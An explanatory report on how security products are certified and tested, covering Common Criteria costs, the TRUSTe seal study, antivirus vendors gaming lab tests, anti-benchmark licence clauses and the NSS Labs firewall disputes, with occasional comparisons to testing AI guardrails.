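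The security target also determines what the certificate covers. IBM's 4758, a tamper-proof device for storing encryption keys, was the first product to get the top rating under a similar American scheme. Anderson and Fuloria write that Cambridge researchers then extracted keys from it by attacking its software. The rating covered only the hardware, which most of IBM's customers had not known. Similarly, a guardrail vendor could write a security target that covers what users type but leaves out the emails an agent reads. The certificate would be genuine but would be no evidence that the product stops the salary attack described earlier.

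### Fees, delays and updates

According to GAO, the fee depends on the lab, the assurance level, the scope of the security target and the product's design. Jean Schaffer, then NIAP's director, gave typical fees in *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004). Daniel Kent, who managed systems engineering for Cisco's federal sales, gave a duration in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006). Two companies have published recent estimates, Bauer Group in its guidance page *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)* and the testing lab CCLab in its advertisement *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*.

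| Source | Assurance level | Fee | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schaffer, 2004 | 2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months |
| Schaffer, 2004 | 4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years |
| Kent, 2006 | not given | not given | 10–18 months |
| Bauer Group, recent | 4 | not given here | about 12–24 months |
| CCLab, recent | 4, with additions | not given here | within 4 months |

The durations differ partly because vendors and labs measure different periods. GAO found that vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate until they receive it, while labs count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Vendors needed about six months on average just to prepare the documents. Even so, Bauer Group allows 6 to 12 months for the evaluation alone, so CCLab is advertising an unusually fast evaluation.

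A fee of this size is a far greater burden for a small company. For a startup with $2 million in annual sales, a level 4 evaluation at Schaffer's prices would take 15% to 38% of its annual revenue. In *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007), Richard Smith, who had worked on evaluations at the vendor Secure Computing, said that the schemes did make products more secure but that vendors decided on business grounds whether to take part. Most chose a modest level: of 186 certified products that Route Fifty counted, 90 were at level 2, 53 at level 4 and only five above level 4.

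A certificate applies to one version of a product. When the vendor releases a new version, it can have the lab evaluate the whole product again or ask NIAP to validate only the changes. In GAO's survey, 10 of 18 federal agencies that bought certified products said the versions on the list of certified products were not the latest. The EU has its own version of the scheme, and certification bodies have been able to issue certificates under it since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has a similar rule. Bauer Group says minor changes need only a maintenance update, while significant ones need a re-evaluation.

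An agent security vendor that released a new version every month would be 12 to 24 versions past the certified one by the time it got its certificate. Evaluating only the changes would be hard, because a retrained prompt filter can give a different verdict on any text, including text it classified correctly before.

### What each way of paying rewards

When the vendor pays to be tested, a lab with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. The sponsor may also control what becomes public. In Britain, the banks' trade association sponsored evaluations of the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs, and kept the results and the lab's name confidential. The standard required that tampering with one terminal should cost an attacker at least $25,000, but Anderson and Fuloria report that tests showed the two most common models were trivial to hack. The banking industry called the terminals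 "Common Criteria Evaluated", but GCHQ, the agency that oversaw the British labs, disclaimed responsibility because nobody had submitted them for certification.

Other vendors pay to publish their results. The testing company SecureIQLab, for example, sells marketing rights to its results. Even if a lab tests every product honestly, buyers can get a distorted picture, because vendors will mostly pay to publicise good scores. Suppose a product detects 90% of attacks, and its vendor pays for five tests of 100 attacks each. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the five will be about 93% on average. If the vendor publishes only that score, it will overstate the product's detection rate by about three points.

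A vendor can also pay for a certification seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites, charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal. A certifier paid this way earns a fee when it grants a seal and loses one when it withdraws it.

Funding tests through subscriptions removes the vendor's influence. Consumer Reports could anger the whole antivirus industry partly because its readers paid for the magazine. But one subscriber can share the results with many people who haven't paid, so a publisher may struggle to fund expensive tests. Publishers also want tests that look impressive, a complaint Kaspersky made about computer magazines.

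Testing that the government funds depends on its budget and priorities. The US government paid for NIAP's reviews of the labs' work. According to GAO, NIAP lost about ten reviewers in fiscal year 2005, while the number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 by early 2006. In slides from that year, NIAP planned for "significantly decreased funding" and a move to charging fees. A foundation that paid for tests of guardrails could also lose interest.

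### Does whoever pays get the result?

Under the Common Criteria, vendors choose the lab, and Ross Anderson argued that they choose the most lenient one. He and Fuloria compared the labs to Britain's competing exam companies, because schools enter pupils for the exams they think are easiest. National authorities are supposed to prevent this by licensing the labs. But Anderson and Fuloria knew of no lab that had lost its licence, even when people later found many vulnerabilities in products it had evaluated.

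They give one example of why a government might hold back. In the late 1990s, France proposed a standard for the digital devices that record lorry drivers' hours, which Britain and Germany considered insecure. France had a British lab evaluate a protection profile that suited French industry. Britain could then object only by casting doubt on its own labs, so it dropped the matter.

Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made a more direct accusation in Route Fifty. He said that vendors who didn't get what they wanted from one evaluator were "walking down the street to a second evaluator". He said people had observed this happening, but the article names no vendor or lab. Vendors have a clear incentive to do this, but neither Shapiro nor Anderson and Fuloria measured how often it happened or whether some labs were easier than others.

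Schaffer told Yasin that every product evaluated so far had been approved. This could mean that the labs were lenient, or that they were strict and kept sending products back for repair until they passed. GAO notes that vendors could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

The certifiers had evidence that testing helped. Schaffer said that it had eliminated exploitable flaws in 30% of products, and that the people who complained about cost and delay had no firsthand knowledge of the process. NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. In response to the audit, atsec (2006), an accredited lab, said that its evaluations already dealt with some of the problems. But GAO could not establish whether the scheme worked, because NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that labs found, partly due to confidentiality agreements between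 labs and vendors.

Money clearly didn't buy an immediate pass, either there or at ICSA Labs. Whether it bought a misleading certificate is harder to test, because someone has to measure the quality of certified and uncertified products independently. Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, did this for website seals. His starting point was that a seal is useful only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

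or in words, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Otherwise, seeing the seal should not make anyone more confident.

Edelman examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

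| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The condition above also failed, since about 1.7 in 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 3.8 in 1,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference was still statistically significant when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's checks. He attributed the difference to bad sites having more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe doing little to keep them out.

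TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman named had never had a seal and was on its customer list by mistake, but removing that site would lower the rate only to 5.3%. TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor did not measure what the seal covered, which was whether a site told users what it did with their data and gave them a choice. Edelman agrees that a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

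The study shows that people were wrong to take the seal as a sign of a safe site, and TRUSTe encouraged them to see it as a mark of trust. But the study does not prove that TRUSTe broke its own rules. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged a more basic failure, that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), and its chief executive said the company regretted not living up to its own standards.

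A second seal in Edelman's data helps separate the effect of payment from the effect of lax checking. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. But it examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. Only 3 of BBBOnLine's 287 sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy. This suggests a certifier can take money from the companies it judges and still be useful.

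The evidence for that is thin, though. If the 287 sites had been untrustworthy at the same rate as uncertified sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal was negative, although too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The stricter seal also did worse as a business. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006.

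Anderson and Fuloria proposed that whoever bears the losses should drive certification. They were writing about the control systems of power stations and factories, whose owners lose money when an attack succeeds. The oil company Shell had agreed to push its suppliers towards one certifier. A large company buying guardrails could do the same by naming the lab and the type of test in its contract, which would stop vendors from choosing an easier lab or test. ABB, a maker of control systems, funded Fuloria's research, and one of its products had certificates from both of the private schemes their paper discusses. This is a reason for caution about the paper's preference for private certifiers over regulation. It is less of a concern for the paper's advice to let customers choose the certifier, because that would give vendors like ABB less control.

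## How antivirus vendors gamed or blocked tests, 2015 to 2017

A vendor can influence a test without paying for it, because the vendor controls the product. In 2015, three labs caught two Chinese antivirus companies doing this. Qihoo 360 had given the labs a configuration that most of its customers did not have, and Tencent had tuned its product to one lab's test programs. Over the next two years, the American vendor Cylance made its product hard for testers to buy while giving prospective customers malware to test it with.

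### Qihoo 360's two configurations

Qihoo had about 509 million monthly users of its PC security software at the end of 2014. Its antivirus product contained four engines, the components that detect malicious files. Qihoo had written one, QVM, and legitimately licensed another from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender. By early 2015 the product was doing very well in tests. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* says it had tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in AV-TEST's latest round on Windows 8.1.

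On 20 April 2015, an anonymous article on a publishing platform run by Baidu, one of Qihoo's rivals, asked how AV-Comparatives could tolerate Qihoo's cheating. The China Daily report *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) cites sources who said the article prompted the investigation by AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin. The three labs checked which engines were running in the products Qihoo had submitted and in the ones its customers used.

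Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the labs' findings. Every submitted product had Bitdefender's engine switched on by default and QVM switched off. As far as the labs could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite defaults. Labs usually test default settings because most users never change them, so the scores were for a product few customers were running. Some of the builds with Bitdefender's engine on were also on pages of Qihoo's websites that looked public, so a lab that downloaded its own copy instead of using the vendor's could still have got the wrong build.

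Qihoo first told the labs that it had adjusted some settings for testing, such as sending online lookups to servers closer to the labs. It confirmed that the engines differed only after several more requests. On 30 April the labs withdrew all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo's products that year.

Qihoo publicly denied manipulating the tests. It said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the labs had confirmed it. It said it left Bitdefender's engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful devices. It also said all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign labs, which counted some add-ons popular in China as malware. Qihoo called the labs' standards outdated and quit their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

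The complaint about add-ons is a reasonable ground for disputing the samples, since people disagree about which unwanted software counts as malicious, but it doesn't justify submitting a different configuration. The defence about computing power doesn't justify it either, because if Bitdefender's engine was too heavy for most customers, a score earned with it did not describe their protection. If Qihoo did declare the configuration, the labs deserve some of the blame, but that is hard to reconcile with the labs having to ask several times.

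It is less clear how much the swap helped. The labs said that the customers' configuration gave considerably less protection, and later results partly support them. AV-TEST's archive page *Qihoo 360* lists October 2017 protection scores for the company's Total Security product of 1 out of 6 with its default engine and 4 with engines from Bitdefender and Avira. AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2017) gives the detection rates behind the lower score. The default engine caught 67% of widespread malware in September and 75% in October, compared with an industry average of 98.5%. But in December 2014, according to the archive, a build labelled QVM scored 5.5 out of 6, the same as Qihoo's product for the global market. The advantage in spring 2015 may therefore have been much smaller than the 2017 scores suggest.

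### Tencent's list of program names

Qihoo responded to the investigation by accusing Baidu and Tencent of the same thing. According to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015), the labs found flags in both companies' products marked with the names of test labs, which implied that the products might behave differently in those labs' tests. The labs cleared both companies at first, because they found no evidence of an advantage and both gave acceptable reasons for the flags.

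At that point, AV-TEST had checked only its protection tests. It then checked its performance tests, which measure how much a product slows down a computer. Andreas Marx, AV-TEST's chief executive, described the evidence in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*.

1. Tencent's performance had improved significantly from one month to the next, which made the lab suspicious.
2. AV-TEST found that the product skipped programs with certain file names. The list included every tool in the lab's performance benchmark. Some were popular, such as Adobe's Acrobat Reader, but others were less common.
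3. The list grew from month to month, and the additions were exactly the tools in the next benchmark.
4. AV-TEST renamed the tools and ran the test again. Tencent's performance fell significantly.

The last step is the most convincing because only the names changed between the two runs, so the product's speed had depended on recognising them. The list alone is weaker evidence, since a popular program might be on it for good reasons.

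John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that Tencent could keep up with the changes because copies of its software sent data back to the company, which made it very hard for testers to keep anything secret (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, 2015). He also warned that malware using one of the listed names could escape scanning. Testers of a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers find secrecy even harder, because the vendor receives the full text of every test attack.

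The check that exposed Qihoo would have missed this, because all recent public versions of Tencent's software had the optimisation. In the company's defence, Wu Bo, a manager in its PC security department, told He (2015), in *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims*, that Tencent had submitted exactly the product its users got, and that it was worth giving up a little security for a large gain in speed. Virus Bulletin agreed that the versions were the same but said that normal users got minimal benefit. Users whose everyday programs were not on the list gained no speed.

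AV-TEST withdrew the affected 2015 awards and certifications, and Virus Bulletin revoked its own for that year. The Register reported that all three labs, including AV-Comparatives, had stripped Tencent of its awards, but Wu said AV-Comparatives had confirmed it would not cancel any. Tencent said it would take legal action against AV-TEST. All three labs promised stricter controls on participants.

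### Cylance's 48 files

Cylance sold businesses an antivirus product, CylancePROTECT, which used machine learning to estimate how likely a file was to be malicious. The company urged prospective customers to run their own trials instead of trusting published reports, and gave them malware to use.

In April 2017, Ars Technica reported on an engineer who had tested several products with 48 files that Cylance supplied. TechSpective's *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2017), a commentary defending Cylance, repeats the main result, that Cylance's product flagged all 48 files and its competitors flagged most of them. The engineer then examined the files more closely. According to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, nine were in question, and checks by the customer, Ars Technica and independent researchers found that seven of the nine were not malware.

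Seven harmless files in a set of 48 are enough to decide a trial that counts every file as malware. Cylance, which flagged all 48, would score 100%, while a rival that caught all 41 real pieces of malware and correctly ignored the other seven files would score 41 out of 48, or 85%. SecurityWeek calculates a false positive rate of just over 14.5% for Cylance by dividing seven by 48, but this is the share of its alarms that were false. Its false positive rate on this set was 100%, because it flagged all seven harmless files. Neither figure would apply to ordinary office files, because nobody chose these seven to represent them.

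Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) says the company shared broken malware files by accident and explains how. Cylance downloaded malware that at least ten antivirus products had flagged, then ran each file through an automatic packer, a program that compresses another program and wraps it in new code. Packing changes a file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so products that identify malware by hash no longer recognise it. But some of the malware had already been packed, and packing it again sometimes broke it. Cylance said it had fixed the problem months earlier by checking that each altered file still worked before sharing it.

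The accident is plausible, and Cylance was right that anybody who ran the files would have discovered it. But the trial would have been unfair even if all 48 files had worked. Cylance had made the files to test its own product and others, so it could have known how each product would do before the customer started. It could also have trained its product on them, although there is no evidence that it did. The same doubt applies when guardrail vendors compare their own products with rivals' on attacks the vendors selected.

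Luis Corrons of the rival vendor Panda said that Cylance imposed its own method on testers, and that customers therefore had to rely on trials with files Cylance had chosen. Vikram Phatak was the most sympathetic outsider. He was chief executive of NSS Labs, a testing company that CrowdStrike had sued earlier that year, and he thought Cylance's approach was sound but its execution "problematic".

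### Did traditional tests favour signatures?

Cylance argued that ordinary antivirus tests were too easy for established vendors. If a tester collects files that antivirus products already flag, those products will score well. Attackers, however, repack their malware until products no longer detect it. A realistic test should therefore use altered files, to show whether a product can recognise malware it has not seen in that form.

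Consumer Reports made much the same argument in 2006, and it is a good objection to tests built on shared lists such as the WildList. But it may not have applied to the leading comparative tests of 2017. SecurityWeek reports, with support from David Harley, that labs used such lists mostly for certification and not for comparisons. An anonymous tester said that he found new attacks by monitoring the threats himself, and believed most labs did too. John Shaw of Sophos, a British rival of Cylance, pointed out that a single customer could hardly run a realistic test large enough to be statistically meaningful.

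Several tests of Cylance's product went ahead, and their results help to judge the argument. *Thoughts on comparative testing* (Sophos, 2016) reports the first and third tests below. The second is the *Real-World Protection Test* (2016) by AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, which the two labs paid for themselves. *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes* (Barker, 2017) reports the last.

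| Test | Attacks | Cylance | Competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV-TEST, December 2015 | malware | 5.5 out of 6 | Sophos 6 out of 6 |
| AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, February 2016 | 110 live malware attacks | 92% blocked | Kaspersky 98% |
| The same test | 40 exploits | 29 blocked | Kaspersky 39 |
| MRG Effitas, June 2016, at Sophos's request | malware minutes old | 91% blocked | Sophos 97% |
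| AV-TEST, reported February 2017 | known and unknown malware | over 97% | average of 42% for five vendors |

The tests in the second and fourth rows count against Cylance's explanation. They used malware that was active on the internet or only minutes old, which should have suited a product designed to recognise new malware, yet Cylance did worse than its rival in both. This evidence is limited because Sophos arranged one of the tests, and the difference in the other was about nine missed attacks against two, which could be luck.

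The gap on exploits, attacks that take advantage of flaws in programs such as browsers, is much harder to explain by chance. The labs' headline scores were 63% for Cylance and 94% for Kaspersky, based on points for how early a product stopped each attack. A product got five points for stopping an attack before any malicious code ran and four for stopping it after that but before the final malware started. Cylance stopped 10 attacks at the first stage and 19 at the second, so it blocked 72.5% of the attacks but got 126 of a possible 200 points, or 63%.

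The five competitors in the last row were Kaspersky, McAfee, Sophos, Symantec and Trend Micro, and two of them had scored 97% or more in the 2016 tests. The average of 42% almost certainly means that AV-TEST used very different attacks or conditions this time. A buyer who saw only this test would conclude that Cylance was far ahead, but the 2016 tests alone would suggest that it was behind. Both conclusions could be true of the attacks tested, so the buyer would have to decide which attacks were more like their own.

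AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Comparison of "Next-Generation" Security Products 2016* (2016) tested four other products in Cylance's category, all marketed as replacing or going beyond traditional antivirus, against 500 recent and widespread malware samples. CrowdStrike's product blocked 98.2%, Palo Alto's 97.6%, and SentinelOne's and Barracuda's 100%. The labs called these rates comparable with those of conventional products. Barracuda's product included a traditional antivirus engine, but the other three results suggest that a test on existing malware did not automatically penalise newer methods. However, the vendors had agreed to take part, so these four products may have been better than average.

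Some of those vendors had also changed their products' settings before the test. CrowdStrike's product ran with file analysis set to "Aggressive" and every protection option on. Unlike Qihoo's configuration, these changes appear in the published report, so a customer can copy them. A customer who keeps milder settings shouldn't expect the same score.

### Keeping testers away

AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas tried to buy a licence for Cylance's product through two IT companies, one in Italy and one in Austria, but neither company could get one. A third party eventually let them use its licence. They later reported that a few unnamed "next-gen" vendors refused to sell to labs, and sometimes cancelled a licence without a refund if they suspected that a lab had bought it anonymously.

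Sophos had a similar dispute with Cylance in 2016. Cylance toured with a live demonstration called "Unbelievable", in which its product beat several competitors. Sophos says a Sophos customer in the Las Vegas audience asked to see how Cylance had configured the Sophos product and found important default protections turned off. The customer insisted on a second run with the defaults restored, and Sophos won.

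Sophos then obtained CylancePROTECT through a reseller, tested it against its own product and posted a video of the result. According to Sophos, Cylance contacted the reseller about licence compliance and threatened "retribution" unless Sophos withdrew the video. Sophos took it down at the request of the reseller, who feared a lawsuit. Cylance (2016) said in a blog post that an established vendor had obtained its product and purposely hobbled it to discredit the technology. The post does not seem to name Sophos.

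Each company accused the other of rigging a comparison by weakening its rival's settings. Both had an interest in being believed, and Sophos made the Las Vegas story public. Sophos also complained that Cylance violated Sophos's product licences by using its products in demonstrations, so Sophos's licence terms restricted comparisons too.

The dispute escalated, and Cylance accused the labs of fraud, software piracy, bias and extortion, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Cylance accuses AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas of fraud and software piracy*, a short summary of a report in the magazine CSO. The labs kept testing Cylance. AV-Comparatives' later *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test* included CylancePROTECT, and the lab bought every product in the test from distributors except Bitdefender's, which the vendor provided.

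### Clauses that forbid publishing results

A vendor can also sell a product to anyone but use the contract to stop buyers from publishing what they find. This is called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose benchmark annoyed Oracle in the early 1980s. Rapoza complained in *Score One for Benchmarks* (2003) that software vendors had included such clauses in their licences for years.

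The best-known court case on the subject concerned security software. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus products and a firewall called Gauntlet, printed a notice on its disks and download page. FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* reproduces the wording. After telling customers to read the licence agreement, the notice listed "other rules and regulations", two of which limited what customers could publish:

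- Customers "shall not disclose the result of any benchmark test" to anyone else unless the company had approved it in writing.
- "The customer will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent".

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Gauntlet. It had apparently asked for permission and been refused, but published anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and Network Associates protested, quoting the notice. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and sued the company. The company replied that it had never enforced the restriction, that it was replacing the wording, and that other software companies had similar terms.

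The court ruled against Network Associates in January 2003, but on narrow grounds. Under its own terms, the licence agreement was the whole contract, and it did not restrict reviews. A customer who read both the agreement and the notice could conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from some outside law. The court found that this could deceive customers and banned the wording. It also ordered the company to tell the attorney general 30 days before introducing any other restriction on publishing tests or reviews. It did not yet set a penalty, because nobody had counted the copies sold with the notice.

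The decision did less for benchmarks than Rapoza suggested in welcoming it as a victory. The judge called the restriction unenforceable but, as Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out, did not explain why. A vendor would avoid the deception that decided this case by putting the same ban in the licence itself, as one of its own terms. Companies that want to share the results of a guardrail trial should therefore check the licence before they start.

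A vendor can protect itself from unfair tests without a ban. In its replacement wording, Network Associates asked testers to contact the company first to make sure they had the current version. This helps keep results for an old version from misleading buyers and leaves testers free to publish.

The table lists the methods from these disputes and what worked against each.

| Method | Example | What worked |
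| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving labs a different configuration | Qihoo | Comparing its default settings with those of the version most customers had |
| Recognising the test programs | Tencent | Renaming the programs and running the test again |
| Supplying the test samples | Cylance | Checking whether each disputed file was really malware |
| Weakening competitors' settings | Cylance, according to Sophos | Restoring the defaults and repeating the demonstration |
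| Refusing to sell to testers | Cylance | Getting access through a customer's licence or buying from a distributor |
| Forbidding publication | Network Associates | Publishing anyway, followed by action from the attorney general |

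## Firewall and intrusion tests: lawsuits, withdrawals and replacements, 2011 to 2026

NSS Labs, the American testing company that CrowdStrike sued in 2017, could test a product without the vendor's consent. It invited vendors to take part for free, and if they declined, it could use a customer's copy. Subscribers paid for the reports. Vendors therefore had little control over its public tests, although some also hired the lab for private ones. When results were bad, vendors patched their products or denied the findings, and CrowdStrike asked for a court order.

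### How NSS Labs compared firewalls

A firewall sits between a company's network and the internet and decides which traffic may pass. NSS Labs' comparisons had four parts.

1. The lab sent a library of exploits through the firewall and recorded which ones it blocked.
2. It also sent exploits in disguise. One such disguise, or evasion, splits an attack into unusual pieces that the firewall fails to recognise but the target computer puts back together.
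3. It loaded the firewall with ordinary traffic to measure its speed, and with malformed traffic to see whether it crashed.
4. It plotted each product's security effectiveness against its cost on a chart, the Security Value Map.

The cost measure was the price per protected megabit, or what a buyer pays for each megabit per second of traffic that the firewall can carry and protect. A simple version is

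price ÷ (throughput × effectiveness)

CyberRatings.org, a nonprofit that publishes firewall ratings, continued the chart after NSS Labs closed. The table shows the formula's results for five of the eight products in the CyberRatings.org *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Report* (2023), based on list prices that include support.

| Firewall | Effectiveness | Throughput (Mbps) | Price | Price per protected Mbps |
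| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versa Networks | 99.48% | 12,160 | $30,851 | $2.55 |
| Fortinet | 99.88% | 11,383 | $40,532 | $3.57 |
| Juniper Networks | 99.94% | 7,572 | $263,105 | $35 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 79.15% | 1,717 | $50,200 | $37 |
| Cisco | 19.50% | 1,537 | $81,482 | $272 |

Juniper's and Palo Alto's firewalls cost about the same per protected megabit, although Palo Alto's was 20 points less effective. A low price or high speed can offset weak protection in this formula, so a buyer who looked only at the last column would miss the difference. The chart shows effectiveness on its own axis, which makes the difference visible.

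### Five of six firewalls fail in 2011

In January 2011 NSS Labs tested firewalls from Check Point, Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper, Palo Alto and SonicWall. All six had ICSA Labs and Common Criteria certification. According to NSS Labs (2011), all but Check Point's failed to stop the TCP split handshake, an unusual way of opening a connection that can trick a firewall into treating an outside attacker as a trusted insider. Three firewalls also failed the stability tests, and Network Computing names them as Fortinet's, Juniper's and SonicWall's.

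The attack had been public for more than a year, and its code was online. NSS Labs' *Enterprise Network Firewalls Leak* (2011) conceded that the certificates were meant only as a minimum standard for government purchases.

NSS Labs had told the vendors about the problem in January and February and worked with them on fixes for two months before publishing, but they still disputed the results. SonicWall said its firewall had included protection since 2004, but it was off by default and NSS Labs had refused to turn it on, according to CIO's *Firewall vendors challenge findings of NSS Labs report* (2011). NSS Labs confirmed that the protection existed, but it had tested the firewalls with their default settings. Customers could still learn from SonicWall's objection that they could fix the problem by changing a setting. NSS Labs warned that the change might slow the firewall or break some applications,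 and SonicWall disputed the slowdown.

Fortinet complained that the lab had used a customer's firewall instead of one that Fortinet had configured for the test. NSS Labs replied that Fortinet had declined to take part, and that Fortinet had set up the customer's firewall with default settings. Fortinet also argued that its antivirus and intrusion prevention components would stop the attack. NSS Labs said they would not, because they look for malicious activity after the intruder is inside. The dispute was partly about whether to test the firewall alone, as NSS Labs did, or the whole product, as antivirus labs do when they let any component stop the attack.

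Cisco denied that its customers were exposed and said in April that it still could not reproduce the attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Network Firewall Vendors Address TCP Split Handshake Vulnerability* (2011), sources close to the dispute said that NSS Labs then demonstrated the attack again and that Cisco acknowledged the problem. By 6 May, Fortinet, Palo Alto and SonicWall had issued patches and Juniper had turned its protection on by default. Cisco offered a workaround that helped in some cases.

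Palo Alto Networks had its fix ready within about a week of the report. NSS Labs retested the firewall, rated it "Recommended" and hosted a webcast with the company. Palo Alto Networks announced that the firewall had passed all the tests, including the split handshake, and had the lowest cost per protected megabit.

Passing a retest is weak evidence that a firewall will stop new evasions. One of SonicWall's firewalls failed to stop several new evasions in an NSS Labs test, a year after the company had scored 100% for evasions. SonicWall pointed out, in its product's favor, that the lab had taken five years and seven versions of its method to find the gap.

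### CrowdStrike asks a court to stop a report

In April 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to privately test Falcon, its endpoint security product. According to the Delaware federal district court's ruling in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, CrowdStrike thought the testing was inaccurate, so NSS Labs did more. While they were discussing a third round, NSS Labs told CrowdStrike that it also planned to test Falcon publicly.

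CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS Labs used a copy belonging to a customer, Constellation. CrowdStrike's terms forbade customers to give outsiders access to the product and prohibited "any competitive analysis". CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, days before NSS Labs was to present its results at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. On 13 February the judge refused to block the report, and NSS Labs published it the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017).

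CrowdStrike made three legal claims, and the judge found none of them likely to succeed.

- **Breach of contract.** The private agreement barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test. The judge saw no convincing evidence that it had.
- **Interference with Constellation's contract.** If Constellation had broken its terms by sharing the product, it had already done so, and an order against NSS Labs would not undo that.
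- **Theft of trade secrets.** NSS Labs had tested Falcon from the outside, by attacking it and recording the results. Its report did not reveal how Falcon detected threats.

The judge also thought that CrowdStrike could repair any damage by publicly rebutting the results, and that a lab could hardly stay in business if any unhappy vendor could stop it from publishing. He cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop customers from assessing a product. His reasoning is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a test despite a restrictive licence, but he was only deciding whether to issue an emergency order and did not strike down CrowdStrike's terms.

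The report rated Falcon "Caution" and ranked it 12th of 13 products, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. The full comparison cost $2,500. Cylance, which had accused other labs of bias, came third and issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating.

The dispute ended in 2019 with a confidential settlement and a retraction. In a statement quoted in SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*, NSS Labs said its testing of Falcon had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured the product with its prevention features on. It apologised for publishing inaccurate results.

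The judge had called the results "likely true" and expected a public exchange of evidence to help buyers decide how far to trust the lab, but buyers got very little of it. Because the settlement is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether NSS Labs apologised because it had found a serious mistake or because the settlement required it. If the configuration was wrong, the ranking had misled buyers for two years. If NSS Labs had published each product's settings before the test, CrowdStrike could have objected in time and everyone else could have judged the objection.

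### AMTSO's standard and the boycott lawsuit

On 22 May 2018, AMTSO adopted a formal procedure for handling such objections. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) sets out how testers and vendors should behave towards each other, but does not prescribe how to attack a product or calculate its score. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Advanced Cloud Firewall (ACFW) CyberRisk Validation Reports 2024* (2024) shows the order of events in one test, with dates.

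1. On 22 November 2023 SecureIQLab notified vendors and posted its test plan.
2. Vendors could comment on the plan from 4 to 11 December.
3. Testing began on 8 January 2024.
4. The lab published its results on 25 March.
5. Vendors had a second chance to comment from 3 to 10 April.

AMTSO then checks the test against the standard. For example, it checks whether the tester had current contact details for vendors and included the test plan with the notice, as in its compliance report on an AV-Comparatives series (AMTSO, 2018).

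A vendor that makes formal declarations can become a "participant" with certain guaranteed rights, but the tester can also include vendors that don't. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* lists one participant and 19 vendors that were only "included". Few vendors seem to use the right to comment either. AMTSO (2025) asked six vendors for comments on the results of another of the lab's web application firewall tests that year and received one, about scoring.

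The procedure doesn't always satisfy vendors. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2018 Endpoint Protection* includes a comment from the antivirus company Avast that it had seen no communication from the tester. Simon Edwards, who runs SE Labs, was AMTSO's chairman when it adopted the standard.

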